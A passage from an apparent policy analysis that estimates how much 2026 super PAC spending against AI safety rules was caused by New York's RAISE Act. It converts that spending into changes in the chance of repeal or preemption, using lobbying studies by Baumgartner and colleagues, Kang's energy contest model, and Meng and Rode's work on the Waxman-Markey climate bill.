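An analyst who counts both transfers between groups and the advertisements they fund would also record the same money twice. For example, Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), and those affiliates bought the advertisements. PaidForPolitics avoids this double counting because its $36.0 million figure excludes $47.0 million of transfers.

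The network finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, by Gage's account, and says it is preparing for 2028. A five-year forecast that runs to 2031 should count that money in the year when the network is likely to spend it, not in 2026. Politicians may also react to the threat posed by a large unspent balance, but that effect should be examined separately rather than by adding the balance to S.

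#### The December reports

The counts above do not use the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by 3 December 2026. Those reports cover 15 October to 23 November, according to the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) filed by MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

The reports will probably change the figures for donations, overheads and cash more than those for candidate advertising, because super PACs have to disclose large election purchases within a day or two. On 1 December, for example, Transformer's tracker showed $2.5 million of candidate spending by Building the Future, but $0 raised and $0 spent, because the group's last full report stopped at 30 September. An analyst who used only the full reports would have missed the group.

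### Attributing part of the money to the RAISE Act

S is $38.5 million. Suppose B, the amount the network would have spent without any AI safety rules, is $8.5 million. Of that, $2.5 million is Building the Future's money, included because Hashim and Irwin describe it as a pro-data-centre group. The other $6 million is an assumed allowance for cultivating friendly politicians. Subtracting B from S leaves $30 million to divide among all AI safety rules and campaigns.

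The best evidence for a link to the RAISE Act is the $8.2 million the network spent against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act. In an early advertisement, the network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. The timing also fits, since the network launched while the bill was awaiting signature.

Good evidence also points to wider motives. According to Fortune, the network said at its launch that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and would work at both national and state level. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the industry's consistent goal and notes that the spending followed the Senate's removal of a preemption provision. California's laws and the proposals in other states gave the industry the same reason to organise.

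The advertisements help little in dividing up the rest. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Advertisers choose the message they expect to win votes, which may have nothing to do with why the donors gave.

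The shares in this table are assumptions chosen to span that evidence. They are not findings.

| Case | Assumed share of the $30M | Spending induced by the RAISE Act | S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | $1.5M | $37.0M |
| Middle | 15% | $4.5M | $34.0M |
| High | 35% | $10.5M | $28.0M |

In the low case, the network would have spent most of the $8.2 million attacking another prominent author of AI legislation if Bores had not written this law. In the middle case, the law caused a little over half of the $8.2 million in spending. In the high case, it caused all of it, plus $2.3 million of the network's other spending.

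The middle estimate also depends on the baseline, B. It would be $5.8 million if B were zero and $2.9 million if B were half the total. All of these estimates are far below the headline numbers. Treating the $250 million total as induced spending would give a figure more than 50 times the middle estimate.

Shares that add up to 100% are useful for bookkeeping but can mislead someone deciding whether to campaign. Suppose California's law and New York's law would each have been enough, alone, to make the donors fund the whole network. Removing either law alone would then have saved nothing, so each law's induced spending would be zero, yet removing both would have saved $30 million. An advocate who controls only one campaign should ask what would change without that campaign, while a coalition deciding whether to pursue state laws at all should use the full $30 million.

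### Counter-spending

Sledge reports that Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter its influence. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its donation, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to more AI regulation (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). At least part of the safety side's spending was therefore a response to the industry's.

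The difference between opponents' and supporters' spending depends on whose list the analyst uses. PaidForPolitics counts $36.0 million for lighter regulation and $26.8 million for stronger regulation, which puts opponents $9.2 million ahead. Gage's figures put supporters $16.5 million ahead. Most of the discrepancy is in supporters' spending, because PaidForPolitics includes only the Public First network, while Gage also includes populist groups and other allies of the safety movement.

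The estimate should include the opponents' extra money (I) and the supporters' response to it (C) as separate inputs, rather than subtracting one from the other, even if both amounts are known exactly. A dollar spent defending a law may have more or less effect than a dollar spent attacking it, and spending by the two sides in different races does not cancel out.

C should include only the counter-spending that the extra opposition spending caused. Unions, technology workers and Democratic donors paid for the populist groups, and some of them would have opposed the industry over jobs or data centres regardless of what Leading the Future did. If, for illustration, each extra opposition dollar led supporters to spend 50 cents, the middle case would have $4.5 million of induced opposition spending and $2.25 million of counter-spending. In the Bores primary, supporters spent about $1.80 for every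 dollar spent against him, but in many other races they spent nothing.

The analyst also has to check whether the chosen effect size includes supporters' response. If a study measured how laws fared after opponents spent more and supporters responded in the usual way, its result already reflects that response, and adding all of C would count it twice. The analyst should then adjust the estimate only if the response is unusually large or small.

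Counter-spending is also a cost, even when it works. Public First could have funded other AI safety work with the money it spent supporting Bores.

### Money aimed at one law can threaten others

According to the news site Common Dreams, Build American AI has opposed state AI rules in general and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt them. If New York's law brought the network more money and some of that money helped pass the framework, California and Illinois could lose their laws too.

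The expected loss from the induced spending is therefore a sum over every rule it endangers:

Expected loss = Δ₁V₁ + Δ₂V₂ + Δ₃V₃ + …

Each term covers one rule. Suppose the opposition spending caused by the RAISE Act raised the chance of preemption by half a percentage point, and preemption would end three state laws of equal value. The expected loss would be 1.5% of one law's value, three times the loss from New York's law alone.

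Opposition spending in one state can scare legislators in others, even without a new federal law. A legislator who saw the network spend $8.2 million against Bores might decide not to introduce a similar bill, which would count as blocking.

An analyst can assign each dollar of spending to one cause, but has to count its effects on every law it threatens. For example, money spent in response to California's laws can help pass a preemption bill that would also override New York's RAISE Act. In the middle case, the RAISE Act caused only $4.5 million of the $38.5 million in spending, but most of the total could affect it. The remaining $34 million is part of S₀, so its effect belongs in the base probability.

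## Reading an effect size from the study of 98 lobbying issues

To estimate r, the factor by which extra opposition spending multiplies the odds of reversal or blocking, an analyst needs records of each side's resources and of which side won in a set of political fights. *Lobbying and Policy Change* is the largest study of US federal lobbying that records both.

The book's data on 98 lobbying issues show a weak overall link between resources and success, but in some estimates a large resource advantage multiplies a side's odds of success by two to five. Some readers have concluded from the data that money makes no difference. In *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, a newsletter post that touches on AI policy, cainhillier cites the book and argues that no clear evidence links higher spending to success. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review on the Effective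 Altruism Forum, put 80% confidence in the claim that well-resourced groups are no more likely to succeed than their opponents, though its author later withdrew the claim.

### How the authors chose the issues

Famous lobbying fights are rarely typical, so Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that filed more, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes.

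On each issue, the researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not they worked together. They found 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom were government officials. They conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue through two Congresses, or about four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
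|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most of the issues involved Congress, and the authors acknowledge that they probably undercounted lawsuits and matters handled only by agencies. The study is therefore more informative about a preemption bill than about a court case or an official's decision not to enforce a law. A Cato Institute review contrasts the book with Marcus Ethridge's argument that interest groups have more influence in agencies than in Congress. If Ethridge is right, money may affect non-enforcement more than these results suggest. The sample also contains no state legislation, so applying the results to a repeal in Albany is an extrapolation.

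### How often the richer side won

The study of 98 lobbying issues combined ten measures of each side's resources into an index, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions, hired lobbyists, former officials on the payroll and membership. The correlation between a side's score and its success was .08 after both two and four years, too small to distinguish from zero.

They also checked, issue by issue, whether the side with more of a given resource won. The book manuscript of July 2008 and the slides for a class that November, Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, give different figures:

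| Resource | Side with more of it won: manuscript | Side with more of it won: slides |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 52% of 64 issues | 52% of 58 issues |
| Campaign contributions | 47% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Former officials as lobbyists | 55% of 40 | 63% of 35 |
| Mid-level government allies | 56% of 55 | 60% of 48 |
| High-level government allies | 45% of 31 | 78% of 23 |

The slides and the published book report the same result for lobbying spending but completely different results for high-level allies, meaning congressional party leaders and the White House. The slides leave out ties and issues with no opposing side, which may explain the difference. The book's figure of 78% seems to be the one to use, since *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014) cites it. Some press accounts describe the figure loosely. *In the lobbies of congress, money matters* (Derewicz) presents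 it as how often the winning lobbyists shared the president's view.

These percentages come from few cases. With 58 issues, a result of 52% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 64%. The researchers wrote that if money bought influence, the split should be more like 80/20, or at least 60/40. The data rule out 80/20 but not 60/40. For high-level allies, the range is about 58% to 90%.

The 52% also combines rich defenders with rich challengers. Challengers usually lose, so an average across both can hide an advantage that money gives to each. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the advocacy group Public Citizen, said in Miller-McCune's *K Street and the Status Quo* (2010) that in his experience corporations succeed about 20% of the time and his own group 5%. That is one lobbyist's impression, and corporations may differ from Public Citizen in what they ask for as well as what they spend.

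### Why "less than five percent" is not the effect of money

According to the book's synopsis, resources account for "less than five percent" of the difference between winning and losing campaigns. This is a share of the difference, so it does not mean that money can change the chance of success by at most five percentage points.

Explained variation is the share of the differences in outcomes across a sample that a variable accounts for. With a single variable, it is the square of the correlation, so a variable with a correlation of .08 explains 0.64% of the variation. Many other things also affect whether a policy changes, including elections, scandals, the president's priorities and chance, so money can explain a small share of the variation even when it matters a great deal in a particular fight.

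Suppose half of all laws face heavy opposition spending and half face little, and heavy spending raises the chance of repeal from 10% to 20%. The spending doubles the risk but explains only 2% of the variation in which laws are repealed. If only one law in twenty faced heavy spending, the effect on each of those laws, Δ, would still be ten percentage points, but the share of variation explained would drop to 0.5%. The share explained therefore depends on how common heavy spending is, even when Δ stays the same.

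Well-funded sides tended to face well-funded opponents. The correlation between the two sides' resources was .44 on issues where policy stayed the same and .40 where it changed. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources. Policy changed on five of the twelve where challengers had far more resources and on one of the seven where defenders did. This is what we would expect if resources help, but with so few issues, chance alone would produce a difference in outcomes at least this large about a quarter of the time.

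Coalitions further weaken the correlation between an individual group's wealth and its success, because rich and poor groups that lobby together get the same result. In a campaign against a tax on phone bills, for example, telephone companies supplied the money and consumer groups supplied public credibility.

### From predicted probabilities to odds ratios

The more useful results come from statistical models that compare each side's resources with its opponents' and treat defenders and challengers separately. The authors measured a side's resource advantage by subtracting its opponents' combined index score from its own. They then estimated how that advantage related to success, holding constant factors such as the administration's position and the number of mid-level allies in government.

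Their predictions compare a side at the 20th percentile of resource advantage with one at the 80th. In other words, they compare a side that does worse on resources than most of the sample with one that does better than most. After two years, the results were:

- A defender's chance of keeping policy unchanged rose from .76 to .94.
- A challenger's chance of winning at least a modest change rose from .17 to .32.

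The odds ratio for defenders is (.94/.06) ÷ (.76/.24) = 15.7 ÷ 3.2, or about 5. For challengers, it is (.32/.68) ÷ (.17/.83) = 0.47 ÷ 0.20, or about 2.3. The percentage-point gains are similar, at 18 and 15, because defenders start so close to certainty that even a large increase in their odds adds few points.

The authors give no predicted probabilities for four years, but their coefficients allow an estimate. In this kind of model, the odds ratio is e^(βd), where β is the coefficient on resource advantage and d is the distance between the two percentiles on the index. The two-year results imply that d is roughly 1.3 for defenders and 1.2 for challengers. Applying those distances to the manuscript's coefficients and standard errors gives these odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals:

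| Side gaining the advantage | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 4.9 (1.4 to 17) | 2.3 (0.9 to 6.1) |
| Challenger | 2.3 (1.1 to 4.6) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.8) |

The intervals are wide, and the models use only 63 defending sides and 107 challenging ones. One of Baumgartner's slides is titled "These models don't work very well". The difference between defenders and challengers could easily be due to chance, although Kang's study of energy lobbying also found that opponents of a bill have the advantage.

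The challenger figure is also uncertain because its two-year coefficient is .72 in the manuscript and .54 in the slides, yet both documents give the same probabilities, .17 and .32. If .54 is correct and the probabilities were left over from the earlier version, the odds ratio is closer to 1.9 than 2.3.

### Applying the ratios to blocking and repeal

The defender's ratio of 5 applies when industry tries to block a proposed rule, and the challenger's ratio of 2.3 or lower applies when it tries to repeal or preempt an enacted one. The table shows how a full move from the 20th to the 80th percentile would change three starting probabilities. The 50% chance of blocking is only an illustration, and the other two are the central estimates for New York's RAISE Act, treated here as base probabilities.

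| Event | Starting probability | With the two-year ratio | With the four-year ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a proposed bill | 50% | 83% | 70% |
| Federal preemption | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Repeal by New York's legislature | 2% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

The two-year ratio suits a bill that must pass within one Congress. The question about the RAISE Act covers five years, so the four-year ratio fits it better. Lobbying continued into the second Congress on 87 of the 98 issues, so the four-year results already include a good deal of renewed effort. This weakens the argument that companies could gain the two-year advantage again in every Congress by renewing their spending. A reasonable central value for reversal over five years is therefore close to 1.1, with 2.3 as a high case.

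A challenger could also count as successful without reversing anything. The .17 and .32 include modest changes, which were usually compromises that gave advocates only part of what they wanted. For the RAISE Act, many such changes would dilute the law. The model assumes that resources multiply the odds of modest and significant change by the same factor, so it cannot show whether spending is more effective at weakening laws than at removing them.

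The supporters' strength also matters. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying*, reanalysed the same 98 issues and found that business was less likely than citizen interests to reach its goals when it faced opposition. When nobody opposed it, business was much more likely to succeed than other unopposed groups. AI safety laws have organised supporters, including Anthropic, so a public attempt at repeal would meet resistance, but a request to narrow a technical definition in a law's implementing rules might not.

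### How far a sum of money moves a side

An analyst who estimates $4.5 million of induced spending, the middle case for the RAISE Act, cannot convert that figure directly into percentiles because the index has no dollar scale. The index averages ten standardised measures, and lobbying spending is only one of them.

Standardising usually means rescaling a measure so that its standard deviation (how widely its values spread) equals one. If the study did this, raising a side's lobbying spending by one standard deviation while everything else stayed the same would move the index by 0.1. The coefficients then imply an odds ratio of about 1.13 for a defender and 1.07 for a challenger. Money can also pay for hired lobbyists, former officials and campaign contributions. If all four measures each rose by one standard deviation, the ratios would be about 1.6 and 1.3, still well below the 5 and 2.3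 for a side that is better off in nearly every respect.

More generally, if R is the odds ratio for the full move between the two percentiles and f is the fraction of that distance that the extra resources cover, then

r = R^f

In the two-year results, a quarter of the distance corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.5 for a defender and 1.2 for a challenger. For most plausible amounts of induced spending, the full-distance odds ratios of 5 and 2.3 are better treated as upper values than as central estimates.

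To find f for a particular sum, a researcher would need the standard deviations in dollars. The researcher could calculate these from the datasets needed to recreate the analysis, which Baumgartner and colleagues have published, but three difficulties would remain.

The lobbying measure covers all lobbying spending by a side's organisations, on any subject. If a company moved $1 million from tax lobbying to an AI bill, its side's score would not change, even though the pressure on the bill would increase.

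The index also counts a dollar the same on every issue. Baumgartner and Leech found in earlier work on lobbying reports that the median issue involved 15 interest groups, while 8 of their 137 issues involved more than 300. A million dollars probably makes more difference on an issue with 15 groups than on one with 300.

The study's data predate super PACs. Its campaign measure covers contributions to candidates and parties, and none of its ten measures includes independent spending on advertisements. The $4.5 million came from a network of super PACs, so it cannot be placed on the index without a separate estimate of the effect of election spending.

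### The administration and other government allies

The administration's position mattered more than resources did. When it defended existing policy, challengers had a .06 chance of winning any change within two years, compared with .24 when it did not. That is an odds ratio of about 5, roughly twice the effect of moving a challenger from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage. For defenders, the chance of keeping policy unchanged was .88 when the administration was not pushing for change and .29 when it was, an odds ratio of about 18. (The models' coefficients imply somewhat larger ratios, 7 and 22.)

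These figures are based on small counts. The administration defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on only one of them within two years. It sought change on 12 issues and got significant change on seven.

Congress repeatedly rejected preemption in 2025 despite President Trump's support. Applied mechanically to that support, the .29 would imply a 71% chance that Congress changes policy within two years. In the 12 cases, presidents may have chosen issues they could win, or given them higher priority. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and it makes the change of president in January 2029 important. If the new president defended state laws, an odds ratio of 5 would lower a 10% chance of preemption to about 2%. Miller-McCune reports that the change of president in 2001 substantially redirected 15% of the issues in the study.

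The study has no equivalent measure for governors, but they clearly affect state laws. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first AI safety bill, and Kathy Hochul obtained the amendments that weakened New York's bill.

Government allies and money are linked, however. Mahoney and Baumgartner used the same data to study why officials become leaders on an issue. They argue that officials have limited time and spend it on issues where they expect to win, so they look for sides with large combined resources and prominent officials already supporting them. The resources of any single group mattered little.

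The models hold the number of mid-level allies constant, so if money helps a side recruit these officials, the models leave out that part of its effect and may understate the effect of resources. They may also overstate the officials' own effect if officials join a side because it looks likely to win, since some of those victories would have happened without them.

### Does existing policy already reflect the industry's power?

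*Lobbying and Policy Change* attributes the weak correlations to the outcomes of earlier policy fights. By its account, wealthy groups have already secured much of what they want, and the remaining disputes are over whether to adjust it. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner told Miller-McCune. One of the book's examples is student lending, in which banks collected fees on government-guaranteed loans and did not need a new law to keep benefiting.

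Baumgartner puts the argument as a simple equation:

Policy = Power + E

E stands for random influences. It follows that

Change in policy = Change in power + E

The balance of power hardly changes over a few years, so policy changes in that time should look random with respect to wealth. The correlation between the two should therefore be near zero even if money had heavily shaped existing policy.

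This works best for an old policy and an established industry. There were no AI safety laws before 2025 probably more because the technology was new than because AI companies had defeated them. The RAISE Act is also new, and Leading the Future did not exist when New York's legislature passed it. The balance of power has shifted since then, and the equation implies that policy will shift too.

The study also mostly compares the level of each side's resources with later changes in policy, whereas induced spending is a change in resources. The study's weak correlations are therefore poor evidence that a sudden increase in spending would achieve nothing. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review of more recent research, describes several ways in which lobbying has an effect.

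Other facts suggest a smaller effect. The RAISE Act probably reflects some of the industry's new strength already, since Hochul weakened it before signing. Supporters of safety rules also have more money, and tallies of spending on the 2026 elections differ on which side spent more. If both sides gained resources at a similar rate, the balance of power may have changed much less than the industry's budget.

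The timing is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Baumgartner expects newly organised interests to change policy only in the long term, but the measured benefit of resources shrank between the second year and the fourth. A new president took office halfway through the study, which could have disrupted earlier advantages, or the two-year result could have been partly luck. Four years may also be too short to see a long-term effect. In *Lobbying Yields Nothing?*, Drutman (2010) called a 40% rate of policy change in that time remarkably high and thought more than half the issues might have changed over a longer period, though more change overall would not show that the richer side had caused it.

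Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since returned to the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, asking whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups. Their conference abstract gives no results, and none of the journal articles listed on Baumgartner's (2025) curriculum vitae, dated that August, reports them.

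## Calculating the effect of a dollar amount with contest models

The resource index in the study of 98 lobbying issues has no dollar scale, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how much $10 million changes a bill's chances. The analyst can instead use a contest model, which takes spending in dollars. Economists use these models wherever rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning, as in lawsuits, patent races and fights over legislation.

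Two studies fitted such models to lobbying in Congress and got very different results. One found that lobbying changed the chance of enactment by about 0.05 percentage points on average across 538 energy proposals. The other found that lobbying lowered one climate bill's chance by 13 percentage points.

### How a contest function works

A contest function is a formula that gives each side's probability of winning from what the sides spend. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the versions in use. The most common is the ratio form:

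P(side 1 wins) = e₁^μ / (e₁^μ + e₂^μ)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two sides' efforts, usually measured in money, and μ sets how much effort matters. If side 1 spends twice as much as side 2, it wins 67% of the time when μ is 1 and 59% of the time when μ is 0.5. As μ approaches zero the contest becomes a coin toss, and when μ is very large the bigger spender almost always wins.

In this version, only the ratio of spending matters, so $2 against $1 has the same effect as $200 million against $100 million. In other versions, the difference matters, so the $200 million contest is far more lopsided. Economists often have to choose between these forms without much direct evidence.

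The ratio form describes lawmaking poorly. It implies that a side with no opposition is certain to win after spending a single dollar, yet most bills fail even when nobody lobbies against them. It also leaves out everything besides money that affects a bill, such as public opinion and party control.

### A formula for bills in Congress

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, uses a version that avoids both problems:

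p = (π + βf Σ s^γ) / (1 + βf Σ s^γ + βa Σ s^γ)

- p is the probability that Congress enacts the policy, after lobbying.
- π is the probability without the lobbying in the model.
- s is one group's spending on the policy, in dollars. The βf sums run over the groups that support the policy, and the βa sum runs over the groups that oppose it.
- βf is the strength of supporters' spending, estimated at 0.00000673 (6.73E-6).
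- βa is the strength of opponents' spending, estimated at 0.000163 (1.63E-4).
- γ sets how quickly the effect of a group's spending tails off, and is estimated at 0.2885.

The formula works like a lottery. Before anyone lobbies, there is one ticket, split into a share π for enactment and 1 − π against it. Lobbying adds tickets to each side, and p is the enactment side's share of all tickets.

Because γ is well below one, a group that spends ten times as much only about doubles its effect (10^0.2885 = 1.94). An opponent who spends the same amount as a supporter adds 24 times as many tickets.

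Let F = βf Σ s^γ and A = βa Σ s^γ. If only opponents spend, p = π/(1 + A), so their spending reduces the bill's chance by the same proportion whether that chance was high or low. If only supporters spend, p rises by F(1 − π)/(1 + F), so the gain in percentage points is largest when the bill had almost no chance to begin with.

### The energy data

Kang collected the proposals in the 2007–2008 Congress that would have created, changed or repealed a federal rule or subsidy aimed mainly at energy companies. Kang analyzed each policy separately, defining a policy as the part of a bill that deals with one issue, and used software to track policies as they moved between bills, which they often do. For example, an extension of a solar tax credit failed along with the energy bill that contained it, then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. A clause preempting state AI laws could also fail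 in one bill and pass in another.

The data cover 538 policies in 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4%, and more than 70% never reached the floor of either chamber. The lobbying data cover 42 large companies and trade associations, which the study groups into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables.

| Who lobbied on the policy | Policies | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
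| Nobody | 78 | 0.0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 167 | 13.8% |

Policies with lobbyists on both sides passed more often than policies that only supporters lobbied for, probably because both sides are more likely to lobby when a proposal has a real chance of passing.

A simple comparison of outcomes therefore cannot isolate the effect of money, and lobbying reports do not break down each coalition's spending by policy. Kang deals with both problems by assuming that each coalition knows the stakes and keeps spending on a policy until another dollar would bring in exactly one dollar of expected benefit. Kang then chooses the estimates that best reproduce which policies passed, who lobbied on each, and how much each coalition spent in total. Because the effect of money is partly deduced from companies' decisions to spend it, the estimates will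 be wrong if companies misjudge what lobbying achieves or employ lobbyists for other reasons.

Kang estimates that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42. The largest effect on any policy was 0.4 points. When both sides lobbied, about 20% of their effects cancelled out, so competition explains only a little of why the average is small. The average remained small under the other assumptions Kang tested, ranging from 0.01 to 0.34 points.

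The paper also gives a larger figure: $3 million or more from a single group could change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. This is the formula's maximum for such a sum, and it applies to spending against a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass. Spending the same $3 million against a policy with an 8.4% chance lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Spending it in favour of a policy raises the chance by at most 0.05 percentage points.

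### How tiny effects can be profitable

Kang estimates that lobbying nevertheless earned the coalitions average returns of 137% to 152%, or $2.37 to $2.52 in expected benefit for each dollar spent.

The explanation is that the policies are worth far more than the companies spend on lobbying. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent an average of $291,588 on each policy it lobbied. That spending pays for itself if it changes the policy's chance of enactment by 0.036 percentage points. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary for general readers, Kang estimates that the policies were worth more than $400 billion in total to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying in the same period.

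The model comes close to assuming that lobbying pays, since its coalitions lobby only when they expect to gain. The size of the return is an estimate that depends on how much the policies were worth. An encouraging check compares those values with government spending figures that the model did not use. For 27 policies, most of them supporting renewable energy, the bill text stated how much the government would spend, and the average was $736 million. The model valued the average policy directly affecting the renewables coalition at $770 million.

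AI companies' willingness to spend heavily is weak evidence that their money has a large effect on the outcome. If preemption were worth $5 billion to a company, spending $10 million on it would break even if it raised the chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points.

The study starts from proposals that members of Congress had already introduced, so its data do not include proposals blocked before that point. Kang notes that some lobbying may determine which proposals are introduced, and that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups may keep others off the agenda.

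### What happened to the policies that failed

Of the 493 policies that failed in 2007–2008, Congress enacted two in the following four years. Both aimed to prevent oil spills and became law in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Members reintroduced only about a third of the failed policies.

In energy policy, blocking a proposal in one Congress usually kept it out of law for at least four more years. This makes blocking more valuable to opponents than it would be if proposals kept coming back. Blocked AI proposals may return sooner while public interest in AI is growing, as California's quick second attempt at a safety law suggests.

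The model predicted that about 6% of the returning policies would pass in each of the next two Congresses, but only 1.3% passed in 2009–2010 and none passed in 2011–2012. An analyst should take π from evidence about the particular bill, not from this model's average.

### Putting $100 million into the formula

Suppose one group spends $100 million on lobbying against a bill and nobody else spends anything.

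1. Raise the spending to the power γ: 100,000,000^0.2885 ≈ 203.
2. Multiply by βa: 203 × 0.000163 ≈ 0.033.
3. Divide the starting probability by one plus the result: p = π/1.033.

The bill loses about 3% of whatever chance it had, so a 50% chance falls to 48.4%.

If ten groups spend $10 million each, each contributes 10,000,000^0.2885, or about 105, and together they contribute 1,046. Multiplying that by βa gives 0.17, so p is π/1.17. The bill's chance falls by about 15%, five times as much as before for the same total spending.

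The companies are the supporters of a repeal or preemption bill, so βf applies. One group spending $100 million adds about 0.1 percentage points when π is near zero, and ten groups spending $10 million each add about 0.7 in total.

| Use of $100 million | Starting chance that the bill passes | One group | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a safety bill | 50% | 48.4% | 42.7% |
| Against a safety bill | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
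| For a preemption bill | 10% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| For a repeal bill | 2% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

From a 50% start, the odds that the safety bill fails rise by a factor of 1.07 with one group and 1.34 with ten.

These sums are far larger than any in the data. A $100 million campaign on one policy would be more than 300 times the coal coalition's average, and nearly half of what all four coalitions spent on all energy policies in two years. With sums this large, small errors in γ produce large errors in the estimated effect. Raising γ by one standard error, from 0.2885 to 0.3235, would nearly double the estimated effect of one group's $100 million.

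The gain from splitting the money follows from the formula, and Kang did not observe anyone get better results by dividing a budget. With γ below one, each group's first dollars have the largest effect, so dividing a budget among more groups increases its total effect. Kang set γ below one because several coalitions often lobbied on the same side, which would not happen in the model if one group's money were a perfect substitute for another's.

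We should not expect an industry to multiply its influence by setting up ten organisations with the same donors and message. The study counts ExxonMobil, Chevron, Koch Industries, the American Petroleum Institute and four other oil and gas organisations as a single coalition. By that convention, AI developers and their investors would form one group, or perhaps two or three if their interests differed. The single-group column is therefore the better guide, and the ten-group column is a high-end estimate.

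In the formula, the effect of extra spending also depends on whether it comes from an existing group or a new one. If a group that already spends $90 million against a bill adds another $10 million, the bill loses a further 0.1% of its chance of passing. If the $10 million comes instead from a separate group with its own interests, the bill loses about 1.6% of its chance. An analyst therefore has to know who spends the induced money as well as how much they spend.

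The coefficients cover lobbying only, so super PAC money cannot go into the formula as it stands.

### The opponents' advantage depends on the formula

Kang compares the 24-fold advantage for opponents to the status quo bias that Baumgartner and colleagues found, and the two seem to match. But the evidence for the advantage is indirect. Policies that only opponents lobbied on did not pass significantly less often than policies that only supporters lobbied on.

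The estimate of this advantage is based on who chose to lobby. In the formula, an opponent's benefit is proportional to π, so there is almost no benefit in opposing a policy that will probably fail anyway. But companies often opposed such policies, which is rational in the model only if opponents' money is very effective.

Kang also tried a model in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In this model, money has its largest effect on policies with an even chance, whichever side spends it. The estimated strengths were 0.00000702 for supporters and 0.00000802 for opponents, a difference that was not statistically significant, and γ rose to 0.380. The average effect of lobbying hardly changed, at 0.04 percentage points.

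The choice of formula matters more for large sums. If one group spends $100 million against a bill with a 50% chance of passing, that chance falls by 0.9 percentage points under the alternative formula, compared with 1.6 under the main one. If the group spends the same sum in favour of a preemption bill with a 10% chance, the alternative adds 0.3 points instead of 0.1. If ten groups spend $10 million each on that bill, it adds 1.5 points instead of 0.6. The main formula may therefore understate how much spending can raise the chance of repeal.

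Estimates of counter-spending are even more sensitive to the choice of formula. Under the main formula, defenders of state laws could offset one group's $100 million in spending on that preemption bill with about $3 million. Under the alternative, they would need about $70 million. An analyst who relied on the first figure could conclude that cheap counter-lobbying makes AI safety laws almost invulnerable, even though most of the defenders' advantage disappears under the alternative formula.

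### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman-Markey, would have capped most US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, but the Senate dropped its version in July 2010. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all lobbying spending at the time.

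Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimate how that lobbying affected the bill's chances. They first use share prices to identify which companies wanted the bill to fail, because lobbying reports do not show this and public statements can mislead.

The method uses prices from Intrade, a betting exchange, to track the bill's chance of passing. Intrade offered a contract that paid out if the United States established a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, and the contract's price served as the market's estimate of that probability. If a company's shares tended to fall when the price rose, after allowing for movements in the wider market, investors expected the company to lose from the bill. For example, if the probability rose by 10 percentage points and the shares fell by 0.2%, the implied loss if the bill became certain to pass would be ten times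 as large, or 2% of the company's value.

The betting market was small, with 143 traders and a total turnover of $190,000, and two of the traders accounted for much of the activity (Meng 2014, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*). The estimates held up when Meng excluded the days on which those two traded. They also showed that companies in industries just above the bill's threshold for free permits did better than companies just below it, so investors evidently understood who would gain.

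After estimating each listed company's stake, Meng and Rode compared it with the company's lobbying spending and interpreted the pattern with a contest model. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than companies that expected to gain. The model implies that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of enactment from 55% to 42%, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. The chance fell even though the expected winners outspent the expected losers, as EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports.

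Some accounts describe this as a 13% reduction. It is 13 percentage points, which is 24% of the original chance. In odds:

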